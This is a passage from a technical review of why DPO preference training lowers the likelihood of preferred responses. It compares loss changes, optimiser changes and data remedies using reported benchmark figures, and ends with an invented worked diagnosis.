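At f = 0.25 the preferred response gains, but the rejected one gains more, so the model moves away from the recorded preference. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a single step whenever the inner product of the two gradients is positive but below ‖g−‖². Based on their measurements of Llama 3-8B's gradients on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, a smaller f would help the preferred response in 71.4% of pairs and narrow the margin in 81.7%.

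Reducing f slightly can have a large effect. With f = 0.95, the typical probability of a token in a held-out preferred response was about 0.22, compared with 0.05 after plain DPO. Yang and colleagues report nearly the same margins for both. At f = 1.05, however, the model soon produced unreadable text.

The effect on quality was less impressive. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings for each of two models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. With Llama 3-8B, seven settings beat plain DPO, the best by 6.74 to 6.51. With Qwen 2-7B, only three did, the best by 7.04 to 6.88. Settings with f near 0.5 were clearly worse than DPO for both models. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift won most direct comparisons when f was close to 1, but the judge in those comparisons had to consider how close each response came to the dataset's reference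 answer. That rule probably gives an advantage to a method that keeps the likelihood of preferred responses high.

DPO-Shift applies the same factor to every pair. Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, reduces the push only for rejected responses that are already unlikely, where the squeezing effect should be strongest. Its loss has the same form, with a gate q in place of f:

q = σ(50 · (p − 0.10))

Here p is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. When p is 0.15, the gate is 0.92 and hardly changes the update. The gate falls to 0.50 when p is 0.10, and to 0.08 when p is 0.05. The training program recomputes q for each pair as the model changes, but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient, so a step can't lower the loss just by reducing the gate's value.

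With these defaults, the gate doesn't close just because data is off-policy. In *3D-Properties*, the maths solutions by Qwen had an average log-probability of −1.12 per token under Baichuan2-33B, which corresponds to p = 0.33. The gate would stay open until training had lowered that average much further.

Besides weakening the push down on the rejected response, Gate-DPO can strengthen the push up on the preferred one. Suppose d+ is 0 and d− is −30, with β = 0.1. In plain DPO, both parts of the gradient have a weight of 0.005. With the gate at 0.1, the loss behaves as if the margin were 3 instead of 30, so the weight on the preferred response rises to 0.043, about nine times its value in plain DPO. The weight on the rejected response is a tenth of that, 0.0043, so it barely changes. Mouiche and Bahi describe both effects, but their experiments don't separate them. Part of Gate-DPO's success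 may come from working like an added SFT term.

### Five losses on the same model

Mouiche and Bahi compared the main loss changes with their plain DPO run on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH. They also tracked responses unrelated to the prompt:

| Loss | Change for preferred | Change for rejected | Growth in margin | Change for unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
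| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift hardly helped here, though Yang and colleagues found that it had a large effect with Llama 3-8B. IPO removed most of the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, and Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO reversed it. IPO and Gate-DPO ended with exactly the same margin, so the difference of about 2 log units in the likelihood of their preferred responses can't be because one separated the pairs further.

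As before, each row combines a fall common to both responses with equal and opposite changes of half the margin. The common fall is 19.1 for plain DPO, 18.0 for DPO-Shift, 5.2 for IPO, 3.1 for Gate-DPO and 2.9 for Cal-DPO. None of the methods eliminates it, but with Gate-DPO and Cal-DPO it is smaller than half the margin, so the likelihood of the preferred response rises.

The three successful methods also ended with little more than half of DPO's margin. If the drop in the log-likelihood of preferred responses under plain DPO grew in proportion to the margin, it would have been about 7 log units at a margin of 8.48, so stopping early wouldn't have matched the remedies. But the drop may well speed up as rejected responses become less likely, which would make stopping early look better. The comparison doesn't include the plain DPO run that would settle this, one that ends at the same margin.

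Gate-DPO also made the preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, using the same thresholds throughout. The largest change was for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, from −7.33 to +11.82. Adding the gate to the other losses also worked, changing IPO's −0.95 to +0.96 and DPO-Shift's −10.60 to +1.23.

### Changing the optimiser

The curvature theory in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* leads to a remedy called logits-SAM, which leaves the DPO loss alone and changes the point at which the optimiser measures the gradient. Each update has three stages. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer's weights W, moves W a small distance ρ uphill, and measures the gradient there:

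W + ρ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

It then applies this gradient to the original weights. The gradient changes most between the two points in directions of high curvature, so the method corrects those directions most.

Under the negative gradient, an error grows by a factor of 1 + ηλ per step, where λ is the curvature. The correction reduces this factor to about 1 + η(λ − cλ²), where c depends on ρ. Because the correction scales with the square of the curvature, one that removes 20% of the growth per step where λ = 1 removes only 2% where λ = 0.1. With η = 0.1, the error in the steep direction (λ = 1) then grows 47-fold over 50 steps instead of 117-fold, while the error in the flat direction (λ = 0.1) grows 1.63-fold instead of 1.64-fold.

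Ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs all the weights and nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Logits-SAM perturbs only the output layer and adds 2–3%. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the likelihood of preferred responses, slowed the decline in the likelihood of rejected ones, and kept the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely.

The answers also improved. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5%. With Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. However, the gains depend on ρ. On Anthropic-HH, one of the three values tested gave a higher win rate against the SFT model than plain DPO did, and the other two gave lower ones.

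The paper also repeated the refusal experiment Razin's team ran with Gemma-2B-IT. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, a much smaller drop than in the original experiment, while DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 81.4%. On held-out prompts, the rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after plain DPO and 75.4% after DPO with logits-SAM. These figures fit a test set of 65 prompts, so the two methods differ by three refusals.

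ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, updates the model without using the gradient of a loss. It tests 1,600 or more small random changes to the output layer, counting a change as successful if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. ComPO then moves the weights towards the successful changes and away from the rest, keeping only the largest entries of the update. If no more than 20% of the changes succeed, it skips the step.

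The reason this should help becomes clear from the geometry. For small random changes, the average update points in the direction

g+ / ‖g+‖ − g− / ‖g−‖

where both gradients cover only the output layer. This is the DPO direction with the two gradients scaled to equal length, so an overlap between them can no longer lower the preferred response's probability. With g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1), the update is (0.11, −0.45). The preferred response gains 0.11 and the rejected one loses 0.24, whereas a DPO step lowers both.

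The share of changes that succeed equals the angle between the two gradients divided by 360 degrees. Apart from sampling noise, a 20% threshold therefore skips pairs whose gradients are less than about 72 degrees apart. On this reasoning, ComPO skips the pairs that overlap most, although it was meant to extract information from pairs that are hard to tell apart.

The ComPO paper's check on likelihoods is small. For one pair under Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of the preferred response rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. The changes in Gemma-2-9B were even smaller. These changes are in the intended direction, but they don't show that ComPO prevents the likelihood of preferred responses from falling over a whole training run.

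The main experiments first ran DPO on pairs whose log-probabilities differed by more than 3 under the reference model, then ran ComPO on 100 of the remaining pairs. Compared with DPO on all pairs, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.6% to 35.8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rose from 24.1% to 26.2%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard dropped from 14.4% to 10.5%. The paper suggests that Arena-Hard favours longer answers, and ComPO had made this model's answers shorter.

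### Whether stopping the fall makes better models

Nearly all of these results come from the people who proposed the method. Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* is a more neutral test. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 losses, including plain DPO, five times each, on pairs the model had generated from GSM8K problems. With 19 comparisons against DPO, some differences will look significant by chance, so Li lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.0026 (0.05 divided by 19).

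No variant was significantly better than DPO. These are the results for the losses closest to the remedies above, along with SimPO, which uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference model:

| Loss | Accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
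| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li's data are too noisy to support the conclusion that developers can safely use plain DPO. Li states that five runs per loss were enough to detect a difference of one point, but DPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A variant would therefore have needed a lead of more than five points to pass the corrected threshold. The study rules out a very large advantage over DPO on this task, but not a moderate one.

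ORPO, DPO-Positive, IPO and Cal-DPO took four of the top five places, which may suggest that preventing displacement helps. ORPO combines SFT with a preference term, and DPO-Positive directly acts to keep the preferred response's likelihood up. But SFT on correct solutions also beat DPO at this model size, by 54.4% to 49.1% in a separate set of runs, so any loss that behaves more like SFT might have done well here whether or not it prevented displacement. The study didn't record likelihoods, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

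The ranking also changed with scale. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA, SimPO reached 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4% and SFT 76.4%, barely above the model's 75.8% before training. Resembling SFT was no longer an advantage, and IPO no longer outperformed DPO.

Other comparisons are inconclusive. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested IPO, ORPO and two other alternatives on writing Amazon reviews in a particular user's style. None beat DPO consistently, and several did noticeably worse on measures of overlap with the user's real review. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that MaPPO, an add-on that incorporates prior reward estimates into the loss, improved DPO and four variants on all three benchmarks. Neither result shows whether preferred responses kept their probability.

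Mouiche and Bahi measured both likelihood and quality. In all 32 of their comparisons, judge models rated the gated version of a loss above the ungated one, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. However, every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so the 32 results aren't independent, and a win rate based on so few prompts can easily be off by 9 points.

The benefit is clearest when training goes on for a long time. Pipano and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from each trained model with those from Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training. The table gives the trained model's win rate:

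| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one epoch, when many developers would stop, DPO was slightly ahead of SquaredPO, though within the margin of error. They also scored almost the same on MT-Bench, 7.925 for DPO and 7.924 for SquaredPO. With more epochs, DPO made the model much worse, though a β larger than 0.01 might have prevented some of this decline. SquaredPO avoided the decline, but even after four epochs its summaries were barely better than those of the untrained model.

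## Remedies that change the training data

Developers can also change the training data and keep the same loss. They can make the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts, discard pairs whose responses are too similar, or replace the pairs with new ones as the model changes.

### Training on both responses first

Ren and Sutherland proposed extending SFT so that, before DPO, the model learns to imitate both the preferred and the rejected response to every prompt. The rejected response is then no longer unlikely when DPO starts, which should weaken squeezing, although DPO has to undo part of this training.

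Extended SFT was also meant to test the theory behind it. On-policy sampling also makes rejected responses likely under the model, but it replaces the responses, so a better result could have several causes. Extended SFT keeps the same pairs and changes only the model that DPO starts from.

They trained two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, one with two epochs of ordinary SFT and the other with two epochs of extended SFT. Both copies then went through identical DPO training and answered 1,000 test questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged which answer was better. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the copy with extended SFT:

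| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extended copy did slightly worse, which makes sense because it had been trained on the worse answers. After DPO, it was ahead in all six comparisons. With about 1,000 questions, the margin of error is roughly 3 points, so only Claude's 51.5% could easily be due to chance. The two judges differed by up to 14 points on the same answers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Extended SFT also didn't remove the risk of training too long. Both judges preferred the extended copy after four epochs of DPO to the same copy after six, ChatGPT in 63% of comparisons and Claude in 53%.

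Mouiche and Bahi later included extended SFT in their comparison on Pythia-410M, also with about 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. It did not stop the preferred responses from losing probability:

| Change in log-probability during DPO | Ordinary SFT first | Extended SFT first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred responses | −11.90 | −12.20 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | −23.26 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 | −20.27 |

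These figures imply a margin of 11.06 for the run with extended SFT, but the paper gives 8.86, so at least one number for that run must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Ren and Sutherland's win rates measure answer quality, which can improve while the preferred responses in the data become less likely. The tests' results are also consistent for unrelated text, which lost about a quarter less probability on Pythia after extended SFT, as expected if extended SFT weakens squeezing. Weaker squeezing would do little for the preferred responses if their likelihood fell mostly because of overlapping gradients.

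The results still disagree, because Ren and Sutherland saw the likelihood of the preferred responses fall more slowly as well. Part of the difference may be noise. Mouiche and Bahi's two figures for plain DPO on this model, −11.90 and −4.84, are 7 log units apart, so a comparison between single runs could hide a benefit of several units. Even with a benefit of 7 units, the likelihood would have fallen.

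Another possible reason is that extended SFT has two opposing effects on squeezing. It makes the rejected response more likely, which weakens squeezing. But it also trains on twice as many responses, and Ren and Sutherland found that the model's top choices were more probable after extended SFT than after ordinary SFT. A more peaked distribution strengthens squeezing. Which effect is larger could well differ between a model with 410 million parameters and one with 1.8 billion, but neither paper varied the two effects separately.

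Extended SFT also added little once the loss itself limited the negative gradient. One version of Mouiche and Bahi's gate responds to the least likely tokens in the rejected response. With this version, the preferred responses gained 1.15 after extended SFT and 1.30 after ordinary SFT.

The method is also risky if the rejected responses are harmful, because DPO may not undo the increase in their likelihood from extended SFT. Ren and Sutherland assume that both responses are often reasonably good, and argue that DPO will push the rejected one down hard enough because its gradient is large when the model can't separate the pair. But if the extended model is also the reference, every pair starts with the usual gradient weight, however likely the rejected response has become. Suppose extended SFT raises a rejected response's log-likelihood from −150 to −110, and DPO then lowers it by 26. It ends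 at −136, still more than a million times as likely as before extended SFT, which may be acceptable for a clumsy answer but not for instructions on building a weapon.

### Dropping the most similar pairs

If pairs of similar responses cause the fall in likelihood, developers can leave them out of the training data. Razin and colleagues tried this in their refusal experiment, where plain DPO had made two chat models comply with more unsafe requests. They kept only the 5% of self-written pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

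They compared this filter with two alternatives. One kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss. The other used the "gold" pairs from the earlier comparison, which were human-labelled responses from other models and had raised the likelihood of preferred responses. All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did.

Ranking the two remedies by the likelihood of preferred responses would reverse the order. With the SFT term, the log-likelihood of preferred responses rose by 20.2 in Gemma-2B-IT and 28.6 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the filter, it fell by 45.7 and 27.7. When IPO replaced DPO, it rose by 10.1 and 20.3 with the SFT term and fell by 45.9 and 29.2 with the filter. So the filter improved the models' behaviour without stopping likelihood displacement.

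This is probably because the filter tends to select pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. In such pairs, the negative gradient doesn't push the model away from refusing. The preferred refusal can still lose probability, but mostly to other refusals.

This filtering discards most of the dataset. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs. When they kept more, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full set. In this small dataset, 15% is about 55 pairs. On a dataset of 60,000 pairs, the same limit would mean discarding at least 51,000.

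There is no reason to expect the limit to be 15% elsewhere. Most pairs in this experiment contained two refusals, so there was little contrast to keep. For a task like this, a developer could also skip the embeddings and keep only pairs in which the judge labelled exactly one response a refusal. That rule needs a clear label for each response, which general chat data rarely have.

On general chat data, CHES filtering has done worse. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, applied it to UltraFeedback and trained a Llama-3-8B model that had already gone through SFT. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions:

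| Training | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

The standard error of DPO's raw win rate is 1.3 points, so the loss from dropping a tenth of the pairs could be chance, though the loss from dropping half is less likely to be. Scoring the dataset took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes it took to train on all of it.

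This is consistent with the refusal result. Two helpful answers to a cooking question can be similar, and if training lowers the probability of both, a third helpful answer may become more likely. Filtering out the pair then prevents little harm and discards whatever the model could have learned from it.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues propose MixDPO, which keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them with SFT instead of DPO. It first runs DPO on the pairs with a clear difference in quality ratings, then runs SFT on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. SFT has no negative gradient, so these pairs can't lower the likelihood of a good response through its similarity to a rejected one.

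The gains on AlpacaEval are large, but they depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5, which sends about half the dataset to SFT, reduced the length-adjusted win rate from 14.4% to 3.8%, roughly the level of the SFT model. At the default threshold, MixDPO also scored lower than plain DPO on Arena-Hard with this model.

MixDPO also probably does not work by removing pairs of similar answers. A small rating gap means that two answers are about equally good, but they can be good in very different ways. In a separate embedding model, the two answers in a pair were further apart on average when their rating gap was smaller. Selecting pairs by embedding distance instead of ratings gave a length-adjusted win rate of 8.8%, slightly below plain DPO.

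### Sampling new pairs during training

A fixed dataset becomes more off-policy with every update. Developers can avoid this with a training loop like the one for Apertus 1.5. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, a scorer picks a good and a bad one, and a DPO step on these pairs updates the policy before it responds to the next batch. If no response to a prompt is clearly better than the others, the training program can skip that prompt.

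The reference model can stay fixed throughout training or be replaced periodically by the current policy. Replacing it resets every margin to zero, so the updates regain their full strength. It also removes the penalty for drift up to that point.

The loop should mainly fix the problem of unlikely rejected responses, because a response has to be reasonably likely for the policy to generate it. If an update halves a response's probability, the response appears half as often in later batches, so training has half as many chances to lower its probability again. A fixed dataset presents the same rejected responses in every epoch, however unlikely they become.

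*P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, measures how likely self-written responses are using perplexity, the inverse of the typical token probability. Across 5,733 self-generated pairs, the 99.9th percentile of the maximum perplexity was 2.48, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.40. Even on average, the maths solutions that Qwen wrote were less likely than this under Baichuan2-33B, with a typical token probability of 0.33.

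Freshly sampled responses can still contain unlikely tokens. Suppose that at each position, the tokens with negligible individual probability have a combined probability of 1%. A 200-token sample then contains two of them on average, and at least one in 87% of cases. Such a token may be what spoiled the response and got it rejected. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, makes these tokens rarer but also makes the responses more alike.

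That similarity is the main reason fresh pairs can make matters worse. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, two sampled responses will both be refusals in 64% of cases. If it refuses 99% of the time, that figure rises to 98%. So as the model gets better at refusing, fewer of its pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant response. Refusal rates also vary between requests, which produces even more matching pairs. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, 65% of Gemma's pairs and 55% of Llama's would have contained two refusals if every request had the same refusal rate, but the actual share was over 70%.

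Drawing more samples per prompt helps, as long as the model still makes mistakes. At a refusal rate of 80%, a set of 12 samples contains both refusals and non-refusals 93% of the time, compared with 32% for a set of two. At a refusal rate of 99%, even a set of 12 contains both only 11% of the time, so the program should skip most prompts rather than rank one refusal above another.

Responses the model writes itself also tend to share stock phrases across prompts, so training pairs can interfere with each other. If "I can't help with that" is the preferred response to one request and the rejected response to another, the two updates push the phrase's probability in opposite directions.

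The loop can include filtering, but the filter has to match the problem. *P²-DPO* computes log π_ref(y+ | x) − log π_ref(y− | x) for each pair and keeps the central 95%, on the grounds that pairs with extreme values are less useful for training. This removes pairs in which one response is far more likely than the other under the reference model. It readily keeps pairs of nearly identical responses, because their difference is close to zero. Removing those pairs requires a measure of similarity or a minimum gap in reward.

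The results so far generally favour fresh pairs. Repeated sampling helped Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, but the larger Apertus model needed DPO on off-policy pairs first. Neither project reports whether the preferred responses kept their probability, so the results show that the models improved but not whether likelihood displacement stopped.

The loop also takes much more compute than training on a fixed set. With 12 samples per prompt, ten never enter a pair. And the model can't learn from answers it never generates, which is a serious limit if the preferred responses in the original dataset came from a stronger model.

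### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a team trains the same model on three preference datasets, A, B and C, with responses of about 200 tokens. In each run, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses falls by 12 log units in total. The team has compared answers sampled before and after training and found that the later ones were worse, so the displacement isn't benign.

To find the cause, the team measures how likely the rejected responses are and how much probability unrelated text loses. It also ranks each dataset by length-normalised CHES score and trains two short pilot runs of equal size, one on the most similar fifth of the pairs and one on the least similar fifth. The numbers are invented:

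| Measurement | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected responses before DPO, log-probability per token | −1.60 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Rejected responses after DPO, log-probability per token | −1.80 | −0.62 | −0.80 |
| Change for unrelated text over the full run | −30 | −3 | −25 |
| Change for preferred responses, pilot on similar pairs | −4 | −9 | +2 |
| Change for preferred responses, pilot on dissimilar pairs | −3 | +2 | +3 |

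The model's own samples have a log-probability of −0.50 per token, which serves as the yardstick.

In dataset A, the typical token in a rejected response has a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.61 in the model's own samples. In the pilots, the similarity between preferred and rejected responses makes hardly any difference, and unrelated text loses far more likelihood than the preferred responses do. This pattern suggests squeezing. Extended SFT, which also trains on the rejected responses, is suitable if a stronger model wrote the preferred responses, they are worth keeping, and the rejected ones are harmless. If the model can write good answers itself, it is better to sample new pairs from it.

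The team can check whether extended SFT worked before running DPO, because it should bring the rejected responses close to −0.50. If DPO then lowers the probability of unrelated text less than before, but lowers that of the preferred responses just as much, as on Pythia-410M, the low probability of the rejected responses wasn't the main reason the preferred responses became less likely. The next thing to try would be a loss designed to keep the probability of the preferred responses from falling.

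In dataset B, the rejected responses are already as likely as the model's own samples, so extended SFT would not help. The pilots differ by 11 log units, which suggests that similar pairs are the cause. The team should remove the most similar pairs first, a tenth at a time, and grade the model's answers after each short run. It can stop when the answers no longer get worse, even if the preferred responses still lose some probability. If too little data is left, it can try SFT on the preferred responses from the discarded pairs. Sampling two new responses per prompt would probably recreate the problem, since the same model would write both.

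Dataset C caused no apparent problems in either pilot. In the full run, the preferred responses gained probability in the first epoch and lost it in the second, after the rejected responses had become much less likely. The pairs were suitable at the start, but the policy has since moved away from them. The easiest remedy is to stop after one epoch. If the model is still improving at that point, the team should continue with pairs sampled from the current policy.
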